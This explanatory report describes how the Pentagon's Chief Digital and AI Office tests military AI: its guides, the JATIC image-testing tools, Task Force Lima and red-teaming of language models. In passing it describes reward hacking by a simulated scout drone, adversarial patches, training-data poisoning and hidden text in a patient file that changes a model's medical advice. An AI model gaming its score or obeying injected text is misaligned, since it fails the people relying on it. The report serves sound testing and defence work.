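# The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Its Program for Testing Military AI

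## The office and how the Pentagon tests AI before fielding it

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the US Department of Defense's adoption of data analysis and artificial intelligence. It also helps the armed services test whether an AI system works before troops depend on it, and whether it keeps working afterwards. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, following an order from President Trump that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programs would continue without interruption. The office published its testing guides under its earlier name.

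*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of CDAO slides from early 2024, divides the office's testing work into three parts. The office writes guidance on good practice, including four guides released in May 2024 (CDAO 2024). It pays for shared software, mainly the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a set of tools for testing AI models. Its staff also help individual programs with their tests, then pass on what they learned. The guidance is for working testers who know military equipment but have little background in AI. According to the slides, the goal is to get these testers 80 to 90 percent of the way to a sound test.

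The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### From the Joint AI Center to CDAO

CDAO grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department set up in June 2018 under its Chief Information Officer. The center coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), and its first assignments included predicting when equipment would need maintenance. Congress also required the center to evaluate AI capabilities continuously and adapt them. That duty later passed to CDAO, according to the DoD Inspector General's review of CDAO's development of AI strategy and policy, *Evaluation of the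 Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024).

*Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022), a talk by CDAO's first chief of testing, Jon Elliott, shows how far the testing work had come by the time of the handover. Elliott described the field around 2017 as one-off solutions and high-level theory. By 2020 it had research that carried over from one system to another, and the first concrete frameworks. He expected to spread these across the whole department by 2024, the year the four guides appeared.

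The handover began on December 8, 2021, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered a merger of four organizations: the Joint AI Center, the Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service and the Office of Advancing Analytics. CDAO opened on February 1, 2022 and reached full operation that June. Hicks had set a deadline of June 1, 2022 for its charter, but the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024) took effect only on November 18, 2024, four days after the Inspector General reported that missing policy had left officials confused about CDAO's responsibilities. Under the charter, CDAO develops methods, tools and best practices for testing and leads policy on AI assurance, the work of establishing whether people have good grounds to trust an AI system.

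On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office, which had reported to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls the change "an effective demotion". It quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint AI Center, who thought the military would conclude that AI was no longer a priority. Supporters of the change expected closer links between laboratories and the field. Andrew Mapes, who was then acting deputy head of CDAO and so not a neutral source, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work faster.

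That argument is mostly about how quickly the military adopts AI, and the department's position on speed has shifted. In the 2022 talk, Elliott presented careful testing as a competitive advantage, arguing that the United States did not have to be the fastest, only fast enough and better. GAO describes the department's January 2026 AI strategy as putting speed first.

### The ordinary steps of a defense test

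If the Army wanted to buy a drone that uses AI to identify vehicles in its camera footage, the program manager, who runs the purchase, would work with a team of testers on a test and evaluation strategy long before a soldier flew the drone. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs operational testing, this planning starts alongside the plan for the purchase. The strategy identifies the test data needed for each upcoming decision and must leave time and money for fixing faults and checking the fixes. For some of the largest programs, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must approve the part that covers developmental testing.

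In developmental testing, engineers check, for example, whether video reaches the model without dropped frames and whether the model finds as many vehicles as the contract requires. Contractors and the services' own test centers do most of this work. Staff of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering oversee it, and the office's *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DT&E)* describes how they monitor programs and recommend which ones need closer attention. For programs on the oversight list, the Under Secretary either approves the developmental plan or gives an independent analysis of the results to the official who will decide the program's future.

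In operational testing, trained soldiers fly the drone on realistic missions in bad weather and against jamming or decoys. Each service has an operational test agency that plans and runs these trials. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which sits above these agencies, chooses which programs to oversee and reports on them independently of the people buying the equipment. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

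In the last step, a senior acquisition official called the milestone decision authority decides whether to field the system, considering the test reports and everything else that bears on the program. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, describes the traditional sequence for aircraft, in which a system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing and one that passes is fielded. Testing ends some years later, when the service declares the system fully operational.

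CDAO's role under the operational testing instruction is to issue guidance on testing AI and coordinate with the two oversight offices on common tools. That role includes no power to approve a strategy, run the decisive trial or hold a system back. Since the 2025 move, CDAO has had the same boss as the staff who oversee developmental testing, which could make it easier to get its methods into use at that stage. The operational test office remains separate.

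### Why AI strains the process

Elliott told a 2022 symposium that driving a truck 5,000 miles around a track is the accepted way to determine its reliability, but that this method "does not work for an AI system", Harper reported in *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*.

Track tests measure a truck's mechanical reliability better than they measure an AI driver's reliability. Mechanical breakdowns happen at a fairly steady rate. If a truck covers 5,000 miles without one, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one breakdown in about 1,700 miles. This calculation assumes that future miles will resemble the ones already driven. But an AI driver fails when it meets something it cannot handle, and repeated laps of the same track present almost nothing new.

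CDAO's slides list five traits of AI systems that worsen problems testers already had: complex decision-making, black-box algorithms, reward hacking, frequent updates and overfitting to training data.

Complex decision-making means choosing among many possible actions in situations that nobody can list in advance. For example, a self-driving supply truck that reaches a washed-out road has to recognize the damage, then decide whether to wait, detour or turn back. If ten conditions affect that choice (light, dust, slope, traffic and so on) and each has five levels, there are nearly ten million combinations, too many for any test range to cover. Elliott acknowledges in the slides that testers can cover only a fraction of the conditions an AI system will face and that generalizing from that fraction is hard.

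Engineers write the decision rules of conventional software by hand. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Artificial ...* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, points out that an AI model instead derives its rules from patterns in training data. Testers therefore cannot find the reason for a black-box model's answer by reading its code. For example, a model that marks missile launchers in satellite photographs may be responding to the shape of the launcher, or to the fresh gravel under most launchers in the training photographs. Either would earn the same score on similar photographs, but a model that relies on gravel could miss a launcher parked on asphalt.

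In reward hacking, a system trained to maximize a score finds a way to raise it without doing the intended job. For example, a scout drone in a simulator might earn a point for every minute that enemy radar fails to detect it. The drone may then score highest by hovering behind a hill and scouting nothing. A test that relies on the same score would pass the drone, so testers need a separate measure of whether it completed the mission. The manual, as issued in December 2024, does not yet cover reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training method in which this problem is most evident.

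Frequent updates make it difficult to time tests of AI models. For example, an air base might use a model to spot small hostile drones, which developers retrain every month as new types appear. If operational testers examined the March version, by September the base would be using the sixth version since then. Retraining the model to recognize a new quadcopter may have made it worse at telling drones from birds. Even retraining on identical data can produce a different model, because the training process involves chance. The old test sequence, with two separate phases and a final milestone, does not easily accommodate these changes. The National Academies study says that the process fails when applied to AI. CDAO's approach is to test earlier in development, when faults are cheaper to fix, and to continue testing after deployment. Testing after deployment is expensive because fielded equipment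 must record sensor data and send it back for analysis, often over poor connections.

A model that overfits has learned the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. For example, a sonar model trained on recordings of a dozen submarines may learn the rattle of one boat's pump instead of the sound of its class, and then miss a sister ship whose pump is in good order. To guard against this, the manual calls for four separate sets of data. Developers train the model on one, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers. They never receive the fourth, an independent set that has no examples in common with the others and must include examples unlike the training data. CDAO's slides, drawing on programs the office has supported, advise keeping some data in reserve because the first attempt at dividing it will almost certainly be wrong.

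Several of these problems, such as frequent updates, also affect ordinary software, and CDAO claims only that AI makes them worse. The problems also compound one another. Overfitting would matter less if testers could read a model's rules and see the mistake, and a huge range of conditions would be more manageable if the system stayed unchanged long enough for testers to explore it.

### Justified confidence

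CDAO's stated mission is to give people "justified confidence" that AI-enabled systems meet their requirements and support the mission through ethical action. It aims for confidence rather than proof because nobody can test an AI system in every condition. Elliott's slides describe justified confidence as arguments plus evidence. The evidence is mostly test results, and the arguments explain why those results should hold for the intended use.

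Whether a model's test results are good enough therefore depends on how it will be used. A model might catch 95 percent of missile launchers and wrongly flag 1 percent of other vehicles. In a region with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, it would flag nine or ten launchers and about a hundred other vehicles. The model is useful to an analyst who checks every flag, because it cuts 10,000 vehicles to about 110 and misses perhaps one launcher. If the same model were connected directly to a weapon, more than nine strikes in ten would hit the wrong vehicle. The same test results justify confidence in the first use but not the second, and a commander could not learn this from a general certificate that the model is "safe" or "95 percent accurate".

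The evidence also has to suit the person relying on it. CDAO's list of these people includes troops, commanders, program managers, regulators, taxpayers and foreign allies. Soldiers have to know when to distrust the system, so it needs trials with soldiers, while a program manager may care more about whether the contractor delivered what the contract required. The phrase "ethical action" invokes the department's 2020 AI principles, which require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

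None of this guarantees that a system will not fail. Jane Pinelis, who headed AI assurance at CDAO, said in GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022) that no system will ever be perfect, and that a system should be judged by whether it is an asset or a liability to the people using it. Elliott said that because some failures will surprise everyone, a system should fail "gracefully", in a way that lets its users recover.

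The idea's weakness is that "justified" has no set threshold. Two honest officials can disagree about whether the same results suffice, and program managers under pressure to deliver have reason to settle for less. CDAO's slides list "how much test is enough?" among the questions AI has made harder but give no number.

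## How the office's four guides tell testers to evaluate an AI system

CDAO's four guides, which the office calls frameworks, date from April 2024. They help testers decide what to include in a test and evaluation strategy. One guide covers the AI model by itself. The others cover the model inside a larger system, the people who use that system, and all of these together on realistic missions. The Army drone that identifies vehicles would need testing at all four levels, because a good model doesn't help if its alerts arrive late or soldiers ignore them.

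### The model by itself

To test a model by itself, testers give it data for which they already know the right answers and compare its output with those answers. They don't need a drone or soldiers, so they can run thousands of images in an afternoon. The guide lists nine things to measure.

| Measure | Meaning | A possible check on the drone's model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How often the output matches the right answer | Count the vehicles it finds, misses and mislabels |
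| Interpretability | How well people can understand why the model gave an output | See whether the pixels that drove the answer lie on the truck or on the road |
| Bias | Errors that fall more heavily on some groups or conditions | Compare error rates for green trucks and tan trucks |
| Robustness | Performance outside the training conditions, including under attack | Add blur, glare or camouflage |
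| Resilience | Ability to recover after a disruption | Send corrupted frames, then clean ones, and see whether the score returns |
| Uncertainty | How sure the model is, and whether it is right that often | Check that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct |
| Drift | Change in performance over time | Repeat the test on each month's footage |
| Representativeness | How closely the data resemble real use | Compare the share of night images with the share of night missions |
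| Latency | Time from input to output | Time the model on the drone's own processor |

Improving one of these measures can worsen another. A larger model may find more trucks but run too slowly on the drone's small processor, so the program has to decide whether to give up some detections or some speed. Programs should also expect to revise their measures as they go, because in CDAO's experience the initial ones turn out to be wrong for the system.

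The basic method is to compare output with known answers, and the guide adds three others. In back-to-back testing, testers run two models on the same inputs and study the cases where they disagree. This suits models that developers retrain often. Suppose the old and new versions each get 950 of 1,000 images right. Their scores are identical, but the new version might fail on 50 images that the old one got right. Back-to-back testing misses mistakes that both models make, which can happen when they are trained on the same data.

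Metamorphic testing helps when nobody has labeled the right answers. Testers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. If they flip an aerial photograph left to right, the model should find the same number of trucks, in mirrored positions. If it finds six trucks in the original and four in the mirror image, testers know that at least one answer is wrong without counting the trucks themselves. However, the method can miss consistent errors, such as when the model overlooks the same truck in both images.

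In adversarial testing, testers look for inputs that make the model fail, as an enemy would. They might alter a few pixels in an image, or paint a pattern on a truck's roof so that the model labels the truck a shed. They can also tamper with the training data to learn whether an enemy could plant a weakness there. Successful attacks reveal faults, but if the testers' attacks fail, an enemy may still have thought of a better one.

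CDAO advises testers to concentrate on conditions that are rare in the training data. A model has been trained on few examples of these conditions, and a randomly chosen test set is unlikely to reveal poor performance on them. If one image in a hundred shows fog, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten foggy images, and failing on all of them would lower the model's overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

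A high average score can hide poor performance in some conditions. In an invented example, a vehicle detector gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, or 95 percent. Fifty of the images show snow, and the detector gets only 30 of those right, so it scores 60 percent in snow and 96.8 percent (920 of 950) on the other images. With only 50 snow images, the 60 percent figure is imprecise, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 72 percent. The testers can be fairly sure that the detector is bad in snow, but they cannot tell exactly how bad.

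How much this matters depends on where the Army sends the drone. Snow images made up 5 percent of the test set. If half of real use is in snow, expected accuracy is the average of 60 percent in snow and 96.8 percent elsewhere, or about 78 percent. Given the uncertainty in the snow figure, it could be anywhere from about 72 to 85 percent. To estimate accuracy in snow to within five percentage points either way, testers would need about 370 snow images, more than seven times as many as they have. After oversampling snow in this way, they would have to weight each condition by how often soldiers will meet it, rather than quote the plain average of the test set.

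CDAO wants test results to guide development as well as the decision to field a system. In this example, the obvious response to a 60 percent score is to collect and label more snow images for training.

### The model inside its system

Scoring well in every kind of weather shows only that a model works on files in a laboratory. The systems integration guide covers what happens once engineers install the model. CDAO's announcement lists five concerns: functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security. For the drone, this means checking whether the assembled equipment works, keeps working, exchanges data with the Army's other systems, runs alongside them without interference, and keeps intruders out.

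Many integration faults have nothing to do with the quality of the model. For example, the drone's camera may compress its video, while the developers trained the model on uncompressed images. Testers can isolate such a fault by adding one component at a time and rerunning the same images. A drop in the score then points to the component they just added. Delays also add up. A model that answers in a fifth of a second passes its latency test, but if compression, radio and display bring the total to four seconds, a truck moving at 50 kilometers an hour travels about 55 meters before its symbol appears on the map.

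Testers can also cause failures deliberately. If they cut the satellite navigation signal, the system ought to warn its users or stop plotting vehicles. It would be much worse if it kept showing trucks in the wrong place without any sign of a problem.

Security and safety are hard to test separately. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot that passes two reviews. Penetration testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether a printed patch in front of the camera could cause the robot to make a dangerous maneuver. The example makes a good case for having security and safety testers evaluate the whole system together.

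### The people using it

Even if an integration test shows that the right symbol reaches the screen on time, the soldier looking at it may not make a better decision. Under CDAO's guide on human systems integration, testers evaluate the system's ability to help people observe and understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. The guide divides this ability into 13 human-factors concepts, including trust and mental workload. Two of them, mental models and boundary awareness, illustrate how the rest work.

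A mental model is a person's working idea of how the system behaves. A soldier might believe that the detector recognizes trucks by their shape, when it depends heavily on the contrast between a truck and the ground. Boundary awareness is knowing where the system stops being dependable, in this case in snow. A soldier can have one without the other. Someone who has only been told not to trust the detector in snow knows about that boundary, but without a sound mental model will not guess that pale sand might cause the same trouble.

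Testers can measure both by showing soldiers a series of scenes and asking them to predict, before seeing the output, whether the detector will get each one right. Testers can then compare the predictions with the detector's actual results. If soldiers predicted well in snow but poorly on pale sand, that would suggest they had memorized a warning without understanding it well.

Boundary awareness can matter more than improving the model. In the invented example, suppose soldiers accept the detector's answers in clear weather but examine every snow image themselves and get 90 percent of those right. If half the images are in snow, the soldiers and the detector together get about 93 percent right, compared with 78 percent for soldiers who accept every answer. A test of the model alone would give the same score in both cases.

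The guide recommends combining evidence from behavior, surveys and interviews. Behavioral evidence includes how often soldiers override the detector and how long they take. Surveys record what soldiers report about trust or workload, in a form testers can compare across people. In interviews, soldiers explain why they acted as they did. Each source is unreliable alone. A soldier may rate the detector as untrustworthy but still accept all of its answers, so that the survey and the logs seem to contradict each other. An interview might reveal that the soldier had no time to check the answers. The remedy would then be a slower pace or a second operator, and retraining the model would achieve little.

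This is probably the least settled of the four areas. In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, DoD (2025) acknowledges that its measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are neither comprehensive nor mature. CDAO had already found in early 2024 that generative AI made it more important to evaluate the person and the machine as a unit.

### Realistic missions

The guide to operational testing keeps the three standard questions of military testing: whether the unit accomplishes its mission (effectiveness), whether troops can operate and maintain the system in the field (suitability), and whether the system withstands attack (survivability). For the drone, testers would naturally compare units that have it with similar units that do not. Identifying more trucks matters little if the convoy gets through just as often.

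The five challenges that CDAO associates with AI all complicate such a trial: complex decision-making, black-box models, reward hacking, frequent updates and overfitting. Overfitting is especially misleading because it can make a system look excellent on a familiar range against a familiar opponent.

One example is a trial in Squad X, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to equip infantry squads with sensors and robots. Engineers spent several days training a sensor to detect people while Marines walked around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded because they didn't look like the walking Marines it had learned to detect. Two somersaulted for much of the way, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

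Eight attempts were enough to reveal a serious weakness. If the attempts were independent, eight misses out of eight imply with 95 percent confidence that the sensor would catch fewer than about a third of such attempts. The two Marines in the box were hardly independent, so the true limit is looser. Had the sensor caught all eight, its detection rate could still have been as low as about 69 percent. A short trial with an inventive opponent is therefore better at finding serious flaws than at ruling them out. The freedom to improvise also mattered, because a scripted opponent who walked toward the sensor would have made it look reliable.

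### Before and after fielding

The guides recommend involving testers from the start of development, when they can still influence the contract. Testers can then ask for access to the model and its training data, insist that a drone record what its camera saw, and point out that a requirement for "95 percent accuracy" doesn't specify the weather conditions. Testers who join after the contract is signed may have to pay extra for these changes or go without them.

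After fielding, nobody supplies the right answers against which to check a drone's identifications, so monitors have to rely on indirect signs, such as a change in the incoming images, a fall in the model's confidence or a rise in how often soldiers overrule it. In the snow example, a monitor that tracked only the weather would raise the alarm when snow went from 5 percent of images to 50, even though it did not measure the detector's accuracy.

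The guides also cover what to do when a monitor detects a problem or an update goes wrong. The unit can roll back to an earlier version of the model, but only if somebody has kept that version and it still runs with the current camera and radio software. The older model also will not recognize vehicles that developers have added since. Recertification is a new decision that a changed system is still fit for use. Repeating the full operational trial after each monthly update would be impractical, so programs have to decide in advance which changes need a few hours of automated tests and which need tests with soldiers in the field. A sensible rule would also count small changes together, because a dozen minor updates can add up to a different model without any one of them triggering a major test.

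### How much testing is enough

The guides set no pass marks. They do not specify how accurate a detector must be in snow, how many Marines it must catch or how large a drop should force a rollback. CDAO admits in the guides that nobody knows how much testing is enough. *Testing and Evaluation*, a CDAO web page for organizations preparing to adopt AI, asks whether they have "clear indicators" for retiring a system but does not suggest any either.

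This makes sense because the same results can justify one use and not another. But CDAO could have given a method for setting thresholds, or worked examples for common uses. Without either, a program can choose a standard that its system already meets. The guides are also only advice, so programs don't have to follow them.

In 2025, Kapusta, Jon Elliott and others from CDAO, the nonprofit research company MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory proposed a more disciplined way to reach a decision. In their "claims-based" approach, a program first states what it wants people to believe, then collects evidence for it. Every program makes the same top-level claim, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. The program then breaks this into smaller claims. An assurance case is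 a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. An assurance plan sets out who will build the case, when, and with what resources.

The process has three phases. In the first, the program describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse, writes the claims, and decides what evidence will count and how reviewers will accept it. In the second, it tests the system, fixes faults, checks the fixes and repeats until the relevant people accept the top-level case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in use, the program monitors the system, collects complaints and incident reports, and reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

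For the invented detector, a smaller claim might be that it finds at least 90 percent of vehicles in snow. The existing evidence of 30 correct out of 50 would contradict that claim, since even the top of the confidence interval is 72 percent. The program could no longer rely on an average of 95 percent. It would have to improve the model, lower the claim where its reviewers can see the change, or remove snow from the defined scope.

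The last of those options is also the weak point, because a program can make almost any claim true by defining the scope narrowly enough. A drone approved only for clear weather is still likely to fly in snow if a commander needs it. The requirement to document foreseeable misuse helps somewhat, but the proposal sets no acceptable level of performance or risk and does not specify who should do the assessing. The developers therefore set the criteria for judging their own system, and the process does not guarantee that a skeptical outsider reviews the case.

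Kapusta and colleagues argue that their approach would also speed up fielding, because programs would know what they have to produce and could reuse one set of test results for safety, security and legal reviews. This is plausible, but they report no trial on a real program and acknowledge that practical use would require more detail. Under the proposal, programs would find it harder to avoid the question of what is "enough", but each would still have to decide for itself.

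When CDAO released the four guides in May 2024, it called them a first step and promised more detail in guidebooks, codebooks and in-depth analyses of special subjects. Its slides from that year describe the guidebooks and codebooks as concrete advice for particular uses, so readers might have expected them to include sample thresholds. In July 2026, CDAO's testing page still listed only the four guides, the office's shared test software and a link to the operational test office. CDAO may have circulated more inside the government, but it does not appear to have published the promised series.

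Other parts of the department have filled some of the gap. In February 2025, the office that oversees developmental testing published a long guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (DoD, 2025), with a section on CDAO's four guides. According to slides about the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a defense information center, comprehensive testing "is no longer feasible" for many AI components. Testers will instead have to describe a system's abilities, limits and risks beyond the conditions they tried, which will change the cost and schedule of tests. DoD's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends assurance cases and task-by-task certification. A drone might, for example, get approval to photograph a road before anyone considers letting it choose a target.

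## Test software for image models and trials of generative AI

To follow CDAO's guide to testing AI models, testers need software that can degrade images, generate attacks and compute scores. CDAO pays for a shared set of these tools through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). JATIC began with models that analyze images, and its tools for blurring photographs don't help test chatbots. The department therefore needed other methods when it began working with language models in 2023.

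### Why CDAO built shared tools

JATIC grew out of a survey of military AI programs. The programs were paying for their own test resources but consistently wanted department-wide support. In its 2024 slides, CDAO lists three underlying problems: testers knew too little about AI, tools were hard to move from one program's computers to another's, and few tools reproduced realistic operating conditions. The slides omit the number of programs that answered, so it is hard to judge how widespread these problems were.

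CDAO limited JATIC to testing models by themselves. The same tools could then serve many programs, whereas testing a complete system requires knowledge of its mission. CDAO started with image classification, in which a model labels a whole picture, and object detection, in which it draws a box around each object and labels it. When CDAO asked companies for prototypes in November 2022, the areas outside JATIC's scope included language processing, systems integration, the evaluation of people working with machines, and performance monitoring, according to *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022).

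Some of the code already existed. In 2022, Elliott had listed several tools, including two from DARPA research programs, one for attacking image models and one for showing which parts of a picture influenced the models. JATIC paid developers to make such research code easier to use. For example, the software company Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on two of the toolkits.

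The tools also had to work together. If ten test tools and ten models all used different formats, testers could need 100 pieces of translation code, one for each pairing. With a common format, they would need only 20, one for each tool and one for each model. JATIC's common format, MAITE, covers models, datasets, changes to the data, and scores.

### One detector, from dataset to report

Suppose a tester wants to use JATIC on the Army drone's vehicle detector. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists four kinds of checks to perform on the images before running the detector.

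The cleaning tool finds duplicates, damaged files and statistical outliers. The bias tool looks for accidental patterns that a model could exploit, such as trucks that appear only in pictures taken at noon. The feasibility tool estimates irreducible error, the mistakes that no model could avoid with the available data, such as confusing trucks and vans that appear as identical three-pixel smudges. The shift tool compares the training images with images from actual operations.

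The shift tool compares images by running them through an existing neural network that turns each one into a list of numbers. Two sets of images with very different numbers probably show different things. But the network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary color photographs, and OpenTeams' *dataeval Shift Tutorial* warns of a mismatch with other kinds of images. With infrared images, for example, the tool might miss a change that affects the detector.

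Next the tester degrades the images with the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which simulates realistic disturbances so that a program doesn't have to wait for bad weather or a faulty camera. In a worked example, NRTK applies five levels of blur and five levels of "salt" noise, which turns random pixels white, to 26 drone photographs. It scores a detector on each set using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed objects and false detections. A detection counts only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. The score drops sharply as the blur or noise increases.

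This demonstration uses only 26 photographs, so it shows how the method works but gives little evidence about the detector. Its code also mistakenly plots the noise results against the blur settings, so the axis labeled as noise runs from 1 to 41, although the actual noise levels ran from 0 to 0.5. A tester who copied the code would produce a chart that looks professional but doesn't show how much noise the detector tolerates.

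The third step is to attack the detector with HEART, a library IBM developed. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional test engineer who worries that an enemy could put a nearly invisible sticker on a tank and make a drone's model label it a civilian car. One of the attacks she loads, projected gradient descent, calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the detector's error. It makes those changes and repeats the calculation, keeping every pixel close to its original value. Another attack confines the changes to a patch. The patch is often the more realistic threat, because an enemy can print one and stick it on a vehicle but would have to break into the drone to edit its video.

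Amelia first tests the detector without an attack, and it gets a perfect score of 1 on five images. The code uses the detector's own confident detections as the right answers, so a perfect score is guaranteed, even if the detector missed half of the trucks. The score is a useful baseline for measuring how far an attack changes the detector's behavior, but the tutorial wrongly presents it as evidence that the detector was accurate to begin with.

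To find out why the detector fails, the tester can make a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that affect a detection. The software covers random parts of the image with masks, reruns the detector and records what changes. If covering a truck's wheels makes the detection disappear but covering the road has no effect, the wheels are salient. This method works on any detector, even if the contractor won't reveal how the detector works, but it is slow. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* says that one image may need 1,000 or more masks, each requiring a separate run of the model, so mapping 1,000 images could take a million runs. OpenTeams recommends mapping a few interesting images, such as those on which an attack succeeded, and having a person interpret the maps.

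Finally, the software turns the results into a web page or PowerPoint slides. A program called Checkmaite lets testers run the main JATIC tools from one screen with little programming and stores results so they can compare models later. CDAO also planned a package called RAVEN for organizations that had no software for managing AI models.

### What JATIC covers in 2026

JATIC has funding through fiscal 2029, according to OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*. Checkmaite has grown beyond its original purpose of connecting JATIC's tools, but it still handles only image classification and object detection. NRTK's main toolkit now includes a JATIC add-on that used to be separate. CDAO has also shared tools through a site restricted to government staff and affiliated research centers, so the public documentation may understate what JATIC offers.

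A detector that does well on every JATIC check could still fail in the field, because the tools cover only the first of the four levels in CDAO's guides. Simulated disturbances also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate, and testers using JATIC would probably not have anticipated the Marines' cardboard box.

### Why language models need different tests

A tester can record in advance that a photograph contains four trucks, but preparing a right answer for "summarize this maintenance report" is much harder because many summaries would be acceptable. Comparing the model's words with a reference summary would penalize good answers that use other words. Human experts can grade the summaries, but they are slow and disagree with one another. A second language model can grade them faster, but testers must then check its grading as well.

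Language models also produce made-up facts, often worded as confidently as their correct statements. Suppose each summary contains 20 factual claims, and each claim has a 98 percent chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, only about two-thirds of the summaries will be free of errors. A reported accuracy of 98 percent would therefore mislead an officer about how often summaries need correcting. Testers have to check individual claims against the original report and look for important facts that the summary left out.

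The wording of a request can also change the model's answer. One sergeant might ask which trucks "can't deploy" and another which are "not mission capable". If the model gives them different lists, a test that used only one phrasing would miss the problem. Testers can write several versions of each question and run each version many times.

Finally, the result depends on the user. If the model recommends the wrong part, an experienced mechanic may notice and ask a follow-up question, while a new recruit may simply order it. To measure this difference, testers need to watch people with different levels of experience complete whole tasks, with and without the model.

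### Task Force Lima

The Deputy Secretary of Defense created Task Force Lima inside CDAO in August 2023 to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI across the department. Its five objectives were to speed up promising projects, connect scattered research, examine what the department would have to change (from training to facilities), educate staff in responsible use, and coordinate with outside partners. The task force gathered roughly 230 proposed uses and set up a sandbox, a separate environment where staff could try models without connecting them to working systems.

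CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, the public summary of the task force's final report, expresses optimism about the number of possible uses but caution about putting them into service. It lists invented facts, unexplained answers, security weaknesses and "limited test and evaluation techniques" as obstacles. The task force also found that purchasing rules designed for hardware hindered continuous testing, and that even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power.

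Its main recommendation on testing was to put test teams inside the pilots. This makes sense for language models, because the testers could see what users really ask and which errors they miss. It also recommended that CDAO keep looking for new test methods, in coordination with the operational test office. Another recommendation was to expand secure military chatbots such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so that employees would be less tempted to paste sensitive information into commercial ones.

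The summary reports the task force's conclusions but gives outsiders little evidence for checking them. It contains no test scores for any model and omits the number of proposed uses that became pilots.

Task Force Lima closed in December 2024. CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to run pilots in the areas that the task force had identified. These range from operational planning, intelligence and cyber operations to personnel, health records and legal analysis, according to CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. An invented fact could do much more harm in an operational plan, where it might send troops to the wrong place, than in a draft job advertisement. The cell also invests in infrastructure for experiments and testing.

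### Benchmarks, bounties and red teams

Alongside the task force, CDAO tried several ways to test language models. In 2024 it hired Scale AI to develop military benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. A good score on a general benchmark, such as a law exam, is little evidence that a model can apply a rule of engagement or read a logistics table full of military abbreviations. Benchmarks also become less reliable once their questions leak into training data, because a model can then score well by repeating memorized answers.

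CDAO also published a generative AI version of its Responsible AI Toolkit, with tools to help programs justify trust in the technology. As with the four testing guides, each program judges its own results.

The office modeled its AI bias bounties on computer security programs in which companies reward outsiders for finding flaws. In a bias bounty, participants look for unfair differences in a model's answers. They might use a form of metamorphic testing, submitting the same medical history for a man and a woman to see whether the model recommends different treatment.

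In a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot, CDAO had a large group of people look for failures in medical uses of language models. People with different knowledge can find different failures. A nurse might notice that a summary omits a drug allergy, and a programmer might discover that text hidden in a patient's file changes the model's advice.

Bounties and red-teaming are good for discovering problems, but the number of failures they find is not a failure rate. If 100 people spend a day trying to trick a model and succeed 300 times, that doesn't show how often the model would mislead a doctor in ordinary use. It might do so less often, because doctors aren't trying to trick it, but it might also make common mistakes that nobody in the exercise thought worth reporting. To estimate the rate, testers would need a representative sample of real medical tasks. They could then turn the failures found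 in the exercise into repeatable tests for the next version of the model.

### From chatbots to agents

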